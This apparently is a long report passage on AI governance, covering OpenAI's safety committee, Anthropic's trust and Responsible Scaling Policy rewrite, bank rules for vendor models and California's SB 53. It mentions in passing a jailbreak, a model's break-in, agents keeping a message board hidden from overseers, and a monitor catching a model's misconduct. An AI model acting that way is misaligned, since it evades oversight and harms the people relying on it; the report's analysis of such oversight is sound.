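The coalition's own scorecard suggests how little outsiders can check. In September the coalition reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and rated five "compliant", including those to keep the company's headquarters in California and leave its charter of principles on its website. It rated eight "presumed compliant", which mostly means it had found no sign of a breach.

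### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), has a different arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

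The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 there were four: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair given who is on it.

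The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once their company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

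The trust's power is not permanent, however. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. Before the offering, the company's certificate of incorporation let the trust's share be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholders, as the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, but loops presumes that it includes a way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust.

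OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a release than Anthropic's trustees do. The trustees choose directors, so to stop a launch they would have to persuade or replace those directors. The directors must also balance stockholders' interests against the public's, even on questions of safety. But the trustees don't sit on the board they appoint, and their institution would lose nothing from a delay. Public investors could not force a launch at Anthropic either, because they can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote.

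Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from a Nasdaq rule that would require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

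### Authority on paper and in practice

Anthropic's board shows how a correct chart of powers can mislead. According to loops, on 7 October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, which a chart would show as a majority, but it had left one of them vacant. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

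Even when a board uses its power, it may not succeed. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its greatest power and dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board's legal authority was never in much doubt, but the board could not run the company without its staff. At Anthropic, founders and employees might be able to defeat the trust with their votes alone, without threatening to resign.

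A short record of vetoes doesn't show whether the committee is effective. Its power could plausibly work without being used, because executives may hold back a model they expect the committee to refuse. Kolter's remark that questions alone delayed some releases fits this explanation. But the record would also be short if the committee never dared to object.

Outsiders could distinguish these cases using evidence from before the decision. For each major model, OpenAI could publish the date the committee received the test results and who helped it assess them. If executives act in anticipation of the committee, they should have changed some releases before it met. Christiano wrote on joining that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify little of the committee's behavior. As far as the public knows, the committee has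 never ordered a halt that OpenAI's executives opposed, so outsiders cannot know whether the executives would obey one.

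## Banks and other organizations that rely on another company's model

A bank that builds a service on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is an outsider too. It does not know who at the developer would delay a dangerous release, or how long a warning would take to reach that person. But if the service harms the bank's customers, they will complain to the bank.

A vendor model is one that an organization uses but another company built and controls. The builder knows what data went into the model, which tests it failed and what will change next month. The user usually gets a description of the product and a way to send it questions. Hospitals, law firms and government offices are in this position. US banks are a good main example because they have used statistical models for decades and their regulators have written down what a careful buyer should do.

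A bank keeps its legal duties when it buys a model from another company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise US banks. Their joint guidance on suppliers, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (reposted by InsuranceNewsNet), says banks must operate safely and lawfully whether they do the work themselves or hire another company to do it.

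### What regulators asked for in 2011

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Regulators wanted banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own. Under the text the FDIC (2024) published, a bank should require the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, supply test results and say where the model might not work. The bank should not rely only on the developer's word about the model's quality.

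The bank should also validate its own use of the model. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply, or compare the outputs with another model's. After launch, it should keep comparing the model's outputs with what happened to its own customers. It should have a contingency plan in case the model becomes unavailable, and enough in-house knowledge to cope if the vendor goes out of business or ends the contract.

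Under the 2011 guidance, each model has an owner with "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance, and separate control staff have the authority to restrict it. Regulators suggested judging model validators' influence by a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or stopped using it in some way, because of their findings.

### The 2026 replacement and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They still advise banks to validate and monitor vendor models, but accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods. The section on vendors no longer mentions a contingency plan. Regulators may have thought their guidance on suppliers was enough, since it covers the end of a contract.

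A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which takes actions with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is left to choose controls for them under its own risk management practices. It is debatable whether SR 11-7 covered such systems either, because regulators defined a model in 2011 as a quantitative method, and these systems can produce text, such as a letter to a customer, rather than numbers.

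The agencies also say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the new guidance, though they may still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. An examiner may therefore find it hard to object that a bank has no plan for losing its model until unanswered complaints have piled up. DeBardeleben has a similar worry that liability comes only after the damage.

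The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same change, announced that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. As of 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions that examiners may ask and documents they may request (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

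On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that banks choose controls based on how much harm a failure could do, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks may identify accountable executives and test their fallback processes, but that the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

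A bank can thus expect questions about generative AI, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework sets a standard for its answers.

### A bank that drafts replies to complaints

Suppose a bank receives 200 complaints every working day, or about 50,000 a year. A general-purpose model from an AI company drafts each reply, and an employee reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. The OCC gives "internal drafting assistance" as an example of a use that could carry less risk than a simple program with permission to move money. But these drafts go to customers, and some grant or refuse a refund. If the employee approves those drafts without reading them, the model's output determines who gets a refund.

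The bank can measure the accuracy of the drafts better than the vendor can, because it knows its own fees and rules and has thousands of old complaints with known outcomes. Suppose the model drafts replies to 300 of these complaints and specialists find no serious errors. By the formula given earlier for tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, which still allows 500 seriously wrong drafts a year.

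The employees are supposed to catch those. The bank can test whether they do by planting errors in some drafts, as Kasneci and Kasneci suggest for human reviewers generally. If employees catch 80%, up to 100 wrong replies a year still reach customers. The bank can also rewrite the same complaint in clumsy English and see whether the model offers a smaller refund.

Another useful figure is how often employees overrule the model. In 2011 regulators treated a high rate of overrides as a sign that a model needed revision. A rate near zero is ambiguous, because the model's drafts may be excellent or the employees may have stopped reading them.

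These results apply only to the version the bank tested. If the bank reruns its 300 cases every week, a change that spoils one reply in 100 has a 95% chance of spoiling at least one reply in the next test. But specialists would have to grade the answers every week, and the bank could send 1,000 replies between tests.

The bank's contract should require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model. The bank could ask to stay on a fixed version for a year and to get 60 days' warning before the vendor retires it. It also needs notice of smaller changes, such as new safety settings, because these can alter the replies without changing the model's name.

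The bank also needs prompt incident reports from its vendor, since it must tell its regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this rule with the regulators' own promise to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of data the regulators hold. That promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce. A vendor's promise to report incidents is much the same if it appears only on a website. In a contract, the bank can include damages or a right to leave if the vendor breaks the promise.

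Even a strict contract cannot make a vendor report something it has not noticed. Anthropic did not discover its model's January break-in until August, and at OpenAI more than 40 days passed before the people in charge of incident response learned of the agents' message board. A careful bank would want the reporting deadline to start at the first internal alert rather than at the end of an investigation, though few vendors are likely to agree.

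Complaints also contain account numbers and sometimes details of an illness or a divorce. The vendor may promise to delete them after 30 days and never to train on them. The bank cannot check whether the vendor keeps these promises by asking the model questions, so it needs a right to inspect the vendor's records or to see a report by someone who has. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

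The bank must name one of its own staff as the system's owner. The head of complaints would be a better choice than the head of technology, because the head of complaints sees what customers are angry about. The owner must be able to switch the model off without permission from the people who track how much money it saves.

The bank also needs a fallback for answering complaints when the model is unavailable or unsafe to use. Finally, it has to provide redress by finding the customers who received wrong replies, correcting the decisions and paying what it owes. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the model drafted each letter. A vendor can help find these customers, but it has no relationship with them to repair and cannot decide that a customer deserves a refund.

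### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Organizations needed fallback plans on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The department cited national security after a reported jailbreak. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), no government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

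According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), news broke on 26 June that Commerce would let certain "trusted partners", including major US firms and government agencies, use Mythos 5. They were the first customers to regain access. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile.

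Suppose the bank in the example had depended on Fable 5. It receives 200 complaints a day, and its 20 employees can each handle 12 with the model's drafts (240 in total) but only five without them (100 in total). The shutdown covered 11 full working days, if the bank closed for the Juneteenth holiday, and would have left it with 1,100 unanswered complaints. With the model back, the employees could clear only 40 more complaints a day than arrived, so catching up would take more than five weeks.

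A contract would not have helped customers much. Anthropic was obeying a government order, so it could not have given them 60 days' notice and probably would not have owed them damages. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic had no way to separate them from American users, so even a US bank with only American employees lost access. Few banks would have thought to ask a vendor whether it could screen users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do this, a bank's foreign employees would still have lost access.

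Still, this was a mild test of continuity planning. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use only three days before the order, so few banks could have built anything important on it. The order named two models, and customers could presumably go back to Anthropic's older ones. Losing a model after a year of daily use would be much worse, because by then the bank may have cut the staff who used to write the replies.

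A second US vendor may not be an independent backup for the first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of vetted organizations. This restriction affected a new release rather than a model already in use, so a bank whose fallback was an older OpenAI model could have switched to it, provided the bank had already run its 300 test cases on that model.

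The likelihood of another withdrawal is hard to judge. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the current arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it. A bank therefore cannot read the terms under which its vendor may lose permission to sell a model.

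### Certificates in place of inspection

Most buyers will never inspect an AI company, so they look for assurance from someone else. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI (Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026)). The FSB (2026) meant them to help boards and senior managers. It asked for comments, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) submitted one.

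AIUC develops AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Accredited outside auditors check a company's controls, AIUC runs repeated technical tests, and AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted on 22 July, discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance and recommends that regulators ask for independent review of high-risk uses of AI, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders where the bank lacks the skill or independence. AIUC does not ask regulators to require its own certificate, but more demand for outside review would be good for its business.

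Some of what AIUC writes goes against that interest, which makes it more credible. It says that certificates don't guarantee safety or transfer accountability away from the bank. It also warns that if everyone relies on a few assurance providers, this could create "correlated false confidence". The developers that shared Irregular as a tester had a similar problem.

AIUC's most useful recommendation is to assess the system as the bank has set it up. A certificate for the vendor, or tests on its model, cannot show that a particular bank has given the model the right instructions and permissions. In AIUC's example, an agent might pay an unauthorized refund. The bank would restrict which payment tools the agent can use, cap the amounts and log each transaction. A tester would then try to make the agent break the rules. The bank, not the tester, would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

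Certificates go out of date quickly. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different safety settings, new instructions and access to another tool. A bank could easily make one of these changes itself within a week of receiving the certificate.

A buyer also has to check which controls a certificate covers. AIUC's comparison of its standard with the FSB's practices lists the controls for reviewing high-risk outputs and for letting a person intervene as optional. The complaints bank relies most on human review, so a certificate that left out those controls would be of little use to it.

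AIUC also argues that banks should not treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it reached a decision. It prefers logs of what the system received, which tools it used, who approved the action and what followed. Anthropic's experience supports this, because one of its monitors caught far more of Mythos 5's misconduct without access to the model's reasoning. But OpenAI now relies on reading models' reasoning to catch trouble early, and logs of completed actions may come too late for that. A bank working out why a customer got the wrong refund needs the logs. It could still use the written reasoning as a warning sign, and AIUC accepts summaries of that reasoning as a supplement to the logs.

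AIUC also wants authorities and industry to work toward "pooled" assurance of AI providers, which could spare each bank from checking the same vendor separately. Small banks would probably gain the most. They would learn more from an audit of the AI company itself than from a certificate for one product, but no small bank could arrange such an audit alone.

### Indemnities and insurance

A vendor can also offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the bank's costs, usually up to a limit, if certain things go wrong. Suppose the vendor caps its payments at one year's fees of $300,000, and a faulty update leads the bank to send 5,000 wrong replies that cost $500 each to put right. The bank owes its customers $2.5 million and must pay $2.2 million of that itself.

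The bank's insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The growth figure is less alarming than it sounds because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. The gaps matter more to a bank that has assumed its existing policy will pay.

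In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers set prices from past losses and may not know what to charge for a technology this new, so an exclusion does not show that AI is especially dangerous.

The best argument for backing a safety claim with insurance is that the insurer loses money if the claim is false, so it has a reason to inspect the bank's controls and charge careful banks less. A low premium from an insurer that has closely inspected those controls is some evidence of safety, and better evidence than the vendor's marketing material.

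An outsider who knows only a bank's insurance premium cannot tell how likely a loss is. An insurer roughly multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, then adds a margin for costs and profit. If the bank pays $30,000 a year, of which $20,000 is the expected loss, it could face a 2% annual chance of losing $1 million or a 20% annual chance of losing $100,000.

A payout is even less informative, because the insurer pays under the terms of the policy whether the loss was a freak event or almost certain to happen. Insurance may also make a bank less careful. Regulators warned in 2011 that extra capital and other cautious adjustments can similarly discourage a bank from improving a bad model. Money also does not undo every harm. A customer who lost a home because the bank wrongly rejected a complaint may get compensation years later and still not get the home back.

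Losses that hit many customers at once are the hardest to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI failure. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can plan for its losses.

If all 1,000 banks use the same model and the failure comes from a faulty update by the vendor, they may all fail at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer with a few hundred million dollars in reserve would go bankrupt if that happened. AIUC suggests that regulators track how many institutions depend on the same model, which would at least show how large such a loss could be.

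*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks as fears for financial stability grew. In the example, each bank would still have to compensate its own customers in full after the insurer failed, while 999 other banks were trying to compensate theirs.

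## Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

AI developers make most of their safety promises in frameworks that they write and can change on their own, whereas a vendor cannot change a promise in its contract with a bank without the bank's agreement. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a version that no longer commits it to hold back models whenever its safeguards fall short.

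Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and built it around commitments to put stronger safeguards in place if a model gained certain dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

### What changed in the text

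Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 revision, took effect in May 2025. It required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards had to resist persistent misuse and stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had not yet written most of the safeguards for more dangerous abilities, but it promised to specify them before training or deploying any model with those abilities.

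The rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), differs on most of the points that matter to an outsider.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model fall short | Use interim measures that give the same assurance. If that fails, replace the model with a less capable one. | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. No general promise to withdraw a model. |
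| Security of the weights falls short | Delete the weights if interim measures fail. Pause training of models at least as capable. | Delay development only in two situations that depend on competitors. |
| Future safeguards | Requirements that Anthropic has to meet | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |
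| Outside review | A roughly yearly check of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus a public review of some Risk Reports |
| Emergencies | Procedures and exercises, including for pausing training | No such promise |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It will also match its competitors' safeguards, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close to having such a model and cannot make that argument.

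In exchange, Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it, so it is at least clear who is accountable for the decision.

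Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer, who would have no financial interest in Anthropic, would see an almost complete report and publish a commentary on it. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots.

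The exercises' removal from the policy matters because a company can have an emergency plan and still be slow to stop, as OpenAI found in June and July. Anthropic may well still run the exercises, but it no longer promises to in this policy.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because Anthropic's executives no longer decide alone whether an outsider looks at their reasoning.

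### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

If Anthropic were three months ahead of a careless rival and paused for six, the world would get a dangerous model three months later, from a company with worse safeguards. The delay might be worthwhile if governments used it to act, but Anthropic could not count on that.

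Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had also been slow to act, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

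Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, potentially for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

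Anthropic made a decision of this kind on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling out that it had took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which is close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

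Karnofsky's point is a serious one for anyone who wants companies to back their safety claims with penalties. If a test result can delay a company's progress by a year, the company has a reason to want a different result, and Anthropic was also judging the results. Removing the penalty is one remedy, but Anthropic could instead have kept it and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

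Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone. While the evidence of danger remains unclear, he expects people to see such a pause as crying wolf, and he thinks some companies not far behind Anthropic would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right about those companies, Anthropic probably isn't in either situation where it still promises to delay.

Anthropic made the change publicly. It kept the old versions of the policy on its website, and Karnofsky published a long defence of the new one. Anyone relying on the promise to pause could stop relying on it that day, whereas a secret breach would have left them trusting a promise the company had already abandoned. Karnofsky also argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies.

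### The case against the revision

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to had said the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The reader called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

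The commitments in the old text had some conditions. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and in a footnote Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. That exception applied only if the rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic acknowledged how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become. In February, Anthropic replaced the policy rather than use the exception.

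Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against this partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and partly because he expected nobody to react when Anthropic used the exception. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

The timing is harder to defend. A promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until one of its models gets close to the threshold. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that meeting the matching safeguards in that time would probably have meant pausing. So Anthropic dropped the promise when it might soon have had to pause. If outsiders expect a company to do this, they can't use its promise to predict how it will behave when the promise becomes hard to keep.

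That is a little too harsh on the old policy as a whole. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a policy much like it, because the work needed help from busy people all over the company. The policy therefore helped Anthropic get difficult work done when the burden was moderate, even though it did not guarantee a pause.

Karnofsky also doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old text misled its readers and the new text is more honest. Critics can agree and still apply the same reasoning to the new text, since Anthropic can also rewrite its promises about Risk Reports and outside review.

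Anthropic could have made the promise harder to rewrite. In the 2025 policy, it committed to publishing changes before they took effect, but it published the 2026 rewrite on the day it took effect, which the new text explicitly allows. Six months' notice would have given employees, customers and governments time to object. Anthropic could also have required the trust's consent to changes rather than its advice. OpenAI, by comparison, cannot end its memorandum with California unless the attorney general agrees.

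### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Anthropic's promise was one of many. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights. By 2024, sixteen companies had signed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

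A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the measures they were looking for, not that the company leaves its weights unprotected. Most of the 11 companies probably restrict access to any weights they keep private, because those weights are valuable property. But a company that protects its weights without saying so publicly gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. A company can also earn points by describing a procedure that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they are meeting their commitments.

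The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer review. The radio programme Here & Now covered it in July 2026, in the segment *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026). According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on the American school scale. They used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

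Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, both a C. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns the most extreme risks. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, which the evaluators called "moving the goalposts". Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses.

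The grades are a poor measure of this retreat. Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, less than five months after dropping its general commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition. A company can do well because its rivals are worse or because it gained on other indicators, so the list of changed commitments is a better guide than the grade to whether it kept its word.

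The institute is an advocacy group and expert grades involve judgement, but anyone can confirm that a commitment was weakened by comparing the old and new texts. A secret breach inside a company may leave no public evidence to check. Reviews of public evidence are therefore much better at catching open revisions than secret breaches, and a company that openly weakens its commitments may look worse than one that secretly breaks them.

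### Four ways a commitment can fail

A company can break a commitment, rewrite it, read it narrowly, or word it so vaguely that nobody can check it. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy contains at least a small example of each.

Anthropic broke a commitment by finishing a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that this and the other lapses it found posed minimal risk, which seems right. Outsiders know about the delay because Anthropic reported it, and testing a model can't show when someone else tested it.

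A technical test can detect a broken promise if the promise is about the model or its safeguards. For example, Anthropic now promises to maintain filters against weapons-related requests that are at least as robust as its first set, the Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could check this by attacking the old and new filters with the same methods, if Anthropic gave them access to both.

Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams rush, so the change may have improved the tests. An evaluation five months after the last one would have broken the 2023 policy but complied with the 2024 one. Detecting such a change requires comparing the two policies, because the model is the same before and after.

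It is harder to tell when a company is reading its policy narrowly. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, and noted that an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. A more important case is the threshold for automated AI research, which now determines when Anthropic must arrange an outside review and when its two promises to delay apply. In February 2026 Anthropic described this threshold as a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold.

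In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold further. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools double it. Progress is then as fast as before, so under the July wording the threshold has not been crossed, despite the doubling. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace does not qualify. This is plausible, and Anthropic published both changes. If it had applied the narrower reading in private, outsiders might never have known.

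Researchers could establish some of the facts in a dispute like this by measuring how much faster a team works with a model than without it. But they could not learn from that measurement whether Anthropic had promised to act based on researchers' productivity or on the overall pace of progress.

A promise to "strongly consider pausing" is too vague to test because nobody can say which result would count as breaking it. Executives could keep it by briefly discussing a pause and deciding against it. Adding a number does not always make a promise testable. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold, but the company admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

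A technical test, then, can detect only one of the four kinds of failure, a breach, and only when the promise concerns the model or its safeguards. Most of the newest commitments concern the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

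Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines like these are easier to check than claims that controls are robust, which two companies could dispute for years. On 1 January, anyone can check the first deadline by asking each company to name its auditor.

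## California's SB 53 and the complaints against OpenAI

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets each company write its framework and then legally requires the company to follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

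### What the law requires

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

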